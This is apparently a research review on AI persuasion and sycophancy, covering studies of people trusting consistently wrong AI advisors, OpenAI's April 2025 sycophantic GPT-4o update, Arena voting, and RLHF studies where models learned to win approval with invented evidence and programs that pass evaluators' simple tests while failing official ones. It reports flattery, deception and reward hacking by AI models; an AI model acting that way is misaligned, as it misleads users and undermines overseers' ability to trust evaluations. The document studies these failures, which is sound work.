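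The reason is probably that an opponent makes falsehood risky. Suppose an unchallenged claim is worth v points of persuasion, and that an opponent exposes a false one with probability q, which costs the speaker c points. A false claim is then worth

(1 − q) × v − q × c

on average. It pays only if q is less than v / (v + c). If being caught costs twice as much as a successful claim gains, the speaker loses by lying once the opponent catches more than a third of the lies. In a private chat, q is close to zero, and a false claim is worth the full v.

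An opponent can also attack true claims. The argument works only if it is easier to expose a falsehood than to discredit a truth, and the verified quotations in this experiment helped ensure that. When the models could argue but not quote, AI judges became less accurate because it was easier to lie for the wrong answer. Judges who saw only quotations did better than judges who saw both quotations and arguments.

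Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not improve the judges' accuracy. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which passage to ask about, but the opposing debater does.

#### From stories to politics

The evidence that debate improves with more persuasive models comes from AI judges, since people judged only a highly persuasive version. The models' training also tends to make them honest, and a more deceptive model might defend wrong answers better. When people chose the wrong answer in a debate, it was most often because the debater defending the right one had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

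Claims about the stories were unusually easy to check because a short text contained the answer to every question and an automatic tool could verify every quotation. A political argument draws on thousands of studies and statistics, some of which contradict each other, and the question is often partly about values. An opponent could still show that a number was invented or a study was misreported, but not that a flat tax is right or wrong.

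A chatbot on somebody's phone also has no opponent. The user could ask a second chatbot to criticise the first, but people who notice nothing wrong have little reason to. To test whether an opponent would help in politics, researchers could apply the reward model from the *Science* study to two chatbots that argue opposite sides in the same conversation, both with access to sources. They could then check whether the two chatbots' claims are more accurate than those of a chatbot that argues alone.

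## How long people trust an AI advisor that is always wrong

People usually have no second chatbot to expose an AI advisor's errors, but they might learn to ignore a bad advisor if they keep using it. Cameron Jones and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026). Their four experiments measured reliance, or how often people ended up choosing the answer the advisor argued for.

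### One question, answered twice

The researchers wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They wanted questions that people often got wrong and discussed a lot. Such questions are a fair test of whether lively discussion leads to the truth. Ninety students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

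In one question, students had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when a person in a canoe drops a rock into the water. It goes down, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the floating canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. Just 19% of the students got this right.

Suppose a participant answers "up" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer is "down". After the other questions, the participant returns to the canoe question in a window that looks like a messaging app. The participant writes first, and the advisor (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) sends short replies. An advisor that is always right argues for "down", while one that is always wrong supports the participant's "up". After at most five minutes, the participant chooses an answer again, rates their confidence again and explains the choice. In some experiments,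 the screen then shows the correct answer (the ground-truth feedback).

Each participant had five such conversations. The first four gave the advisor a track record of being always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

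In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and whether it was right no longer depended on its track record. Even a "helpful" advisor that had given four correct answers could now be arguing for a false one.

### With and without feedback

In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had felt very unsure of. The 123 students in the first experiment got feedback after every conversation, and the 128 in the second got none.

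| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Followed in the fifth, with feedback | Followed in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The advisor's record affected whether students followed it only when they got feedback. Even then, 61% followed an advisor they had just seen fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance because they were so unsure.

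An advisor that is always wrong about two-option questions is as informative as one that is always right, since you can pick the other option. When the advisor disagreed with these students, they only had to keep their first answer. They had started to learn this, following the advisor in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Reliance rose again in the fifth, probably because they were less sure of their own answer.

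The discussions made people more confident but not more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%. The advisor was right about half the time on that question, so accuracy could have improved only if people had followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and they didn't. People who exchanged more messages with the advisor were no more likely to follow it.

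#### Confident, correct and talked out of it

The third experiment was a harder test for the advisor. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have conversations or see only a one-line hint with the advisor's answer. Each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer.

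| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The study's abstract correctly cites the 67% and 21% as evidence that people learn to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones, but the 67% are people who gave up a correct answer for a false one. Feedback made students less likely to follow an advisor that was always wrong and more likely to accept a good advisor's first mistake.

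Following the good advisor was still reasonable, because people had no way of knowing that its fifth answer would be wrong. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so an advisor that had been right four times out of four was probably a better guide than their own certainty.

Without feedback, more students followed the advisor that had always been wrong (48%) than the one that had been right (38%). Jones and colleagues do not treat this as a real difference. The two groups had only 97 students in total, and a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 35% of the time if the advisor's record had no effect. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from a 10-point lead for the good advisor to a 30-point lead for the bad one. So the experiment doesn't show that people prefer bad advisors, and it can't rule out a modest preference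 for good ones. It shows more clearly that the advisor's record mattered much more with feedback than without it.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

Students who got no feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, an advisor that disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But students who had heard four false answers were no warier in the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

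People can also follow an advisor they consider unreliable. In the first experiment, students gave the always-wrong advisor 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them followed it. They rated it about equally likely that the advisor was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

People relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected them to start out wary and to trust the advisor more as it proved reliable. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that display how reliable their answers are, found a similar asymmetry. Participants' trust rose by 0.45 points when they learned that an answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points when they learned that it was wrong. If such changes simply added up, an advisor would have to be right about 76% of the time to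 keep people's trust steady.

People may trust an AI advisor highly at first because they assume that machines are confident. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had people watch a human or an AI agent make choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a pattern. Participants thought the AI was more confident even when it behaved identically to the human. The effect was weaker for judging emotions, a more subjective task, and depended on what participants believed about the agent's abilities.

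People who can check an AI's answers but don't can still be misled when it is wrong. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced the assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where participants hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. These made up 45% of answers for short videos and 60% for long ones. Participants' confidence in their answers hardly changed.

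### Hints and human advisors

In the third experiment, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. But a good record made both more persuasive to a similar degree. With feedback, people seem to learn that a source is usually right, much as they would with a weather forecast, and the experiment found no solid evidence that rapport adds to this.

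The fourth experiment recruited 386 adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up with their advisor's answer 83% of the time when the advisor was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when the advisor was human.

| Followed in the fifth conversation | Advisor right four times before | Advisor right twice before |
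|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Human advisor | 51% | 45% |

Only GPT-5 clearly benefited from a good record. The human advisors often knew little about the question and had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Hearing explanations like this may cancel out the credit an advisor gets for having been right.

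### When the truth has an advantage

A true answer had an advantage only if the listener was already confident. From the conversations in which truth did not depend on the advisor's record, the researchers estimated how often an AI advisor changes someone's mind:

| Listener's initial confidence | Wrong at first, advisor argues for the truth | Right at first, advisor argues for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
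| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Someone who is 90% sure of a correct answer is harder to mislead, but still gives it up more than half the time. People gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence.

The truth's advantage also required a conversation. In the third experiment, one-line hints that disagreed with the student worked about equally well whether they were true or false. In a conversation, a false argument has time to fail. One question involved a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but some advisors had to argue for day 5. GPT-4.5 gave up defending that answer in 54% of those conversations. Without the conversations in which the advisor gave up, the truth's overall advantage just misses statistical significance, although the link with confidence remains.

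Some truths are also hard to defend. Advisors had more success denying that 0.999… (with endless nines) equals 1 than explaining that it does.

In the fourth experiment, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Humans did worst when they had to argue for a false answer to a question they had answered correctly. People's discomfort with lying may give listeners some protection that they don't have against a chatbot instructed to deceive.

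### Flattery and thinking hard

To see which tactics worked, Jones and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 label the 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as mathematics, appeals to authority and compliments on the person's intelligence. Flattery was the most consistent predictor of success. In an analysis of only the advisor's opening messages, flattery multiplied the odds of success by 2.49. For example, if 70% of people followed an advisor that opened without a compliment, about 85% would follow one that opened with a compliment.

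This is a correlation, and it could run the other way, because an advisor may compliment people who already seem to agree. The researchers tried to rule this out by accounting for what participants had written first, including any disagreement, but they note that only an experiment with randomly assigned flattery could settle it. Flattery isn't essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was very persuasive but flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

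Misleading statements also predicted success, but the two people who checked the labels often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Their disagreement is a problem for detecting such statements automatically.

People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who said they had studied physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right but were no harder to persuade. Knowing a subject may not help people much against a fluent argument unless they make the effort to examine it.

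### Long answers and confident wording

GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors', which may have helped it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of length directly. Participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question and estimated the probability that it was correct. In one set of experiments, they saw the answer with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), with a short one (24 to 34 words), or in a nine-word statement that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

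Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, where guessing would give 50%. In the political experiments, long replies also contained more factual claims, which might have persuaded people on their merits, but here the extra words didn't help people spot errors.

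The models' explanations did not fully convey how likely their answers were to be correct. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 75 to 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for people reading the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on human preferences is part of the cause, because people like detailed answers and models learn to sound convincing.

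#### Saying "I'm not sure" at the right moment

Participants trusted an answer much less if it began with "I am not sure" than if it began with "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by selecting only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match. In this simulation, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Each question had four options, so a person who realised that the model was probably wrong still had to choose among the other three. With only two options, they could have picked the one the model rejected.

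People can make better decisions when an AI advisor hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers.

The benefit of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of an AI system's responses were wrong hedged only those. People then accepted 34% of the wrong responses instead of 59%. When the system used its own uncertainty to choose where to hedge, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct responses, and people rated those responses as less likely to be correct. A real advisor has to use its own uncertainty because it can't identify its wrong answers in advance.

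### Five short conversations

The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. The fourth experiment used a broader sample but gave everyone feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. Conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average, out of the five allowed.

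The questions were unusually hard, and many had answers that seem wrong at first. People may do better on subjects they deal with every day, or resist the advice more strongly on politics, where they care about their opinions. It is also hard to generalize from five conversations in one sitting to someone who has used the same chatbot for two years and has occasionally found out that it was wrong. In daily life, feedback is partial and often comes late or from a source that may be mistaken.

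No ordinary advisor is wrong every time, either. An advisor that is wrong one time in ten gives people far fewer chances to notice that it is bad, so the experiment made a bad advisor easier to detect than it would usually be.

### Reliance as a score

Suppose a company compares two advisors, one always right and one always wrong, and keeps the one its users follow more. The users never learn the correct answers. If they ask about things they already feel sure of, the company will probably keep the advisor that is always right. The first four conversations of the second experiment were about such questions. When an advisor disagreed with students, they followed it 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong.

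People usually seek advice about things they are unsure of, and in those cases comparing advisors by how much users rely on them could favor either the accurate or the inaccurate one. On the final question of the first experiment, students followed 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, a difference that could be chance. If users can't tell which answers are true, the result would depend on something else, such as which advisor writes longer answers or compliments users more. Reliance is therefore a better measure of accuracy when people have less need for the advice.

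A reliance score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the advisor is right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) set the AI system's accuracy at 70%, so the researchers could say that people should accept about 70% of its answers. That acceptance rate would be far too high for an advisor that is right 40% of the time.

A person can accept answers at the ideal rate and still judge them poorly. If 70% of the answers are correct, someone who accepts exactly those answers makes no mistakes, while someone who accepts 70% at random makes the right decision only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Both get the same reliance score, so the researchers also looked separately at how people handled the incorrect answers.

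Asking people how much they trust an advisor doesn't solve the problem. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, notes that a transcript shows what users say next but mostly doesn't show what they believe or later decide.

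A company could instead mix in some questions whose answers it already knows, and compare how often people accept the advisor's correct and incorrect answers. If people accept the correct ones much more often, they can tell the two apart, but if the rates are nearly equal, their reliance on the advisor is not evidence that it is accurate. The company would still have to check the answers in that sample, which is the work that measuring reactions was supposed to avoid.

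## Votes and thumbs-up as the measure: the GPT-4o update and Arena

Developers can also ask people directly whether they like an answer. ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and visitors to the website Arena vote for the better of two answers. Companies use this kind of feedback to train models and decide which version to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about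 24 hours.

OpenAI published two post-mortems. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. The second (2 May) is longer and explains how the company trained and tested the update.

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

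Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such changes can still do harm together. Suppose an honest answer has a total reward 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and two training changes each cut that lead by 0.3 points. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.1 points, but with both it trails by 0.2.

Strong training magnifies these small differences. If an honest answer and a flattering one were equally common before training, the formula for the ideal end point of RLHF with β = 10 gives the following results. Without the changes, the honest answer ends up 55 times as common as the flattering one. With one change, it ends up 2.7 times as common. With both changes, the flattering answer ends up about seven times as common as the honest one.

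#### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI states as fact that it added a reward based on user feedback, had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update despite some testers' doubts. It is more tentative about why the model changed. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. The company believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

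The reward for thumbs-up clicks is therefore a plausible but unproven cause. To test it, OpenAI could have trained the same update without that reward and compared the two models. Neither post-mortem reports such a comparison.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also tested its chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. None of these tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk.

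The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like the new version. But training had already rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up clicks, so the test was not an independent check. A model that had learned in training to win clicks with flattery would also do well in the test.

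OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify as a problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and favourable reactions from users, and released the model. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

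The testers' doubts were the only evidence in the review that pointed to the problem, and OpenAI could have investigated them before the release. Still, the decision to release the update is easier to criticise in hindsight. A few people's vague unease is weak evidence, and a company that let it overrule every A/B test would have little reason to run the tests.

User feedback, one of the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release, also helped reveal the problem. People's reactions can contain much more information than a count of clicks. For example, a user who writes that the chatbot praises all their ideas, even terrible ones, has described the fault precisely.

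#### The promised changes

In the first post-mortem, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This may help if people tire of flattery, but it still measures users' reactions, and someone can be satisfied with wrong advice for years.

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

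### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

Later OpenAI models do better on tests of sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5. Lower scores mean less sycophancy.

Anthropic uses Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds test conversations with the model being tested and another grades them. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), the grades run from 1 to 10 and reflect how often a behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Anthropic grades sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions separately. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about as well on sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. But Anthropic's expert testers found it prone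 to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", so hands-on testing can reveal weaknesses that a good score doesn't show.

A model can also overcorrect for sycophancy. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Measuring both faults makes overcorrection easier to detect, whereas a test that only penalized agreement would reward a model for contradicting everybody.

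OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can stop the company's own staff from using a model widely. OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking skills and its ability to act without supervision, so they don't show how well the company now screens for flattery.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors can type any prompt, then compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. They learn the models' names only after voting, which stops them from choosing a model because they like its brand.

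Arena fits its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model and reports them on the same Elo scale that Khan and colleagues used for debaters. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Because the ratings are fitted to all the votes at once, they allow comparisons between models that have never been paired. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be about 200 points ahead of C and beat it 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe each model. If A wins on poems and C wins on programming, the result depends on what visitors ask.

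A rating measures how often voters prefer a model's answers, not how often those answers are right. Jung and colleagues found that voters sometimes prefer wrong answers even in mathematics.

#### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to favour longer answers. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale.

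In August 2024 Arena introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds terms for length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the equation that predicts the votes:

log-odds that voters prefer A = rating of A − rating of B + w₁ × difference in length + w₂ × difference in formatting

The ratings in this equation are in log-odds, which Arena converts to its usual scale. Arena estimates the ratings and the weights w₁ and w₂ together from the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. If that extra length alone would produce a 60% win rate, the adjustment gives the two models equal ratings.

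The adjusted rating estimates how a model would do against other models whose answers had the same length and formatting. The adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may penalise a model whose answers are longer because they explain more. The original adjustment also didn't cover flattery, a cheerful tone or false confidence, which may win votes too.

#### The version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

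In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. But that score came from an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the model that people could download. The experimental version wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis.

Meta had labelled the version experimental in its announcement, but Arena's operators said the company should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They changed their rules and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge the answers themselves. When they tested the version Meta had actually released, it ranked 32nd.

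Voters presumably did prefer the experimental version's answers, but the score was misleading because readers took it to describe the released model. Style control would not have been a sufficient warning, because the experimental version still ranked fifth with the adjustment. The gap between second and 32nd place also shows how much a company can gain by adapting a model to the voters, but not how much of that gain came from style and how much from better answers.

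### What votes capture that a fact test misses

A fact test needs questions with known answers, but many people ask for something else, such as a wedding toast, a gentler way to word an email or an explanation a ten-year-old can follow. They are well placed to judge whether the result suits them. Voters can also penalise an answer that is correct but useless. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and gets 1,000 words on protein chemistry has reason to vote for the other answer, even though a fact-checker might find no error.

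Arena also gets new prompts constantly, which makes it harder for a model to score well by memorising answers. The prompts show what visitors want help with, rather than what the designers of a fixed test thought to ask.

But voters judge an answer before acting on it, so they don't yet know whether the toast will fall flat, the email will cause offence or the egg will be raw. Many also judge quickly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ratings often come from untrained, anonymous people who may spend only about a minute on each one.

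### Training on approval while measuring correctness

Wen and colleagues trained two small models, each on a different task, to win approval and then checked whether the models' answers had become more accurate. Both models are now old.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with experience in reading and question-answering had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments from the debate study by Khan and colleagues, and the other learned from votes on Arena.

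In the programming task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. The researchers used 250 questions for each task.

| | Reading, reward from similar judgements | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
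| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval there does not come from a different mix of right and wrong answers.

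After training on similar judgements, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about which of two answers was correct, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become lazier. But most people would need at least 15 minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and with more time the evaluators might have caught many of the errors.

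#### How the wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model also made up evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments more consistent. In one case the model made up statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

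The programming model learned to write wrong programs that could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before training. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

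The programming reward, however, was based on tests rather than human ratings. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63). It is technically a truth measure, because a program either passes a test or fails it, but the two tests check so little that a model can pass them without solving the problem. More varied tests would make that harder.

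Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem here came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Nobody had to ask the models to deceive for this to happen, and it doesn't show that the models intended to. Training can reinforce a convincing argument for a wrong answer even if the model has no concept of the evaluator.

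### Where sycophancy arises in training

Three studies from October and November 2026 tested whether models learn sycophancy mainly from ratings, as OpenAI's account might suggest. They used open models whose developers had published versions from different stages of training. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining, which produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, followed by preference training, which teaches the model to give the kind of answers that people or AI judges prefer.

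Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three models, which gave nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3 was the only one of the models in which it raised all three scores:

| OLMo 3 7B | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
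|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates or accommodates the user in personal and social questions | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in the last training stage, which came after preference training and rewarded answers a program could verify. Rewarding correct answers on checkable tasks does not necessarily stop a model from echoing people's politics.

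Preference training may still have influenced the earlier stage indirectly. More advanced models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and a new model that copies their answers could pick up their sycophancy before anyone rates its own answers. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the companies behind the advanced models don't publish their training data. Even if ratings were not the main source of sycophancy, they did lean towards it. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in all three models' preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by the model's internal activity.

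#### Firm answers and weak resistance

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes the user objected only after the model had answered.

Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. This makes sense for a system trained on human writing, where agreement often follows an expert's statement.

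The results were different when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version, starting with the fine-tuned one, dropped them more often than its base model did. Preference training then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 family of models and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

The researchers also measured how firmly a model held its answer. Let the lead be the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the one the user suggests, and let the push be the amount by which the user's claim reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if

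push ≥ lead

If a claim has a push of 2, a model with a lead of 1 can switch its answer while a model with a lead of 5 keeps it, although the claim influenced both equally. Training after the base stage made the leads two to twenty times as large, so the later models switched less often when the claim was in the prompt. A low rate of changed answers can therefore mean that a model has large leads, which will also make it harder for a user to correct a real mistake.

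Large leads gave much less protection in conversation. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the later models adopted it on 12 to 52% of the questions they had got right. The rate rose to 61 to 100% when the user suggested it after the model had answered.

#### How much a model yields, and on which questions

The largest of the three studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 model versions from 30 lines of development. In one of its moral questions, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user state the opposite opinion. From how often the model then changed its verdict, they subtracted how often it did so after a neutral remark, because models sometimes change their verdicts without any pressure.

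In most model lines, models gave in to pressure before fine-tuning began. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra chance of a changed verdict jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when developers added data that included instructions and responses. In the Swiss model Apertus, that extra chance stayed low until fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points. The typical change from base model to final model was 11 points, in either direction.

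This result partly conflicts with that of Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly resisted objections. The studies used different models and questions, and a model may also abandon a verdict that researchers wrote for it more easily than an answer it chose itself. But both studies found that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Neither rules out OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o, because a new reward can increase a tendency it did not create, and OpenAI was explaining a change between two versions that had both already been through all these stages.

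Later training also largely determines which questions a user can sway a model on. Hermes 3 and Meta's own version are built on the same Llama base, but when the user called the act in the peanut question acceptable, the chance of a changed verdict rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and from 49% to 60% in Meta's version.

Huang and Cai tried to predict the 20% of questions on which the final Tülu 3 70B gave in most. Predictions based on the same model just after preference training were 90% correct, but those based on a different model from the same base were only 50% correct. A company that retrains its chatbot from an earlier stage therefore can't assume, when testing the new version, that it will have the same weak spots as the old one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its post-mortem, each with new post-training.

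## Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Flattery is easy to detect when a model drops a correct answer because a user objects, but harder when someone asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly, because that question usually has no correct answer to compare with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots take the user's side in such cases and how this affects the user.

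### How often chatbots take the user's side

The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of texts. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, people affirmed the user's past or planned actions in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more. The second set contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

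The study's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is apparently a difference in percentage points, because a percentage increase from the forum's baseline of 0% would be undefined. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of the people who asked for advice.

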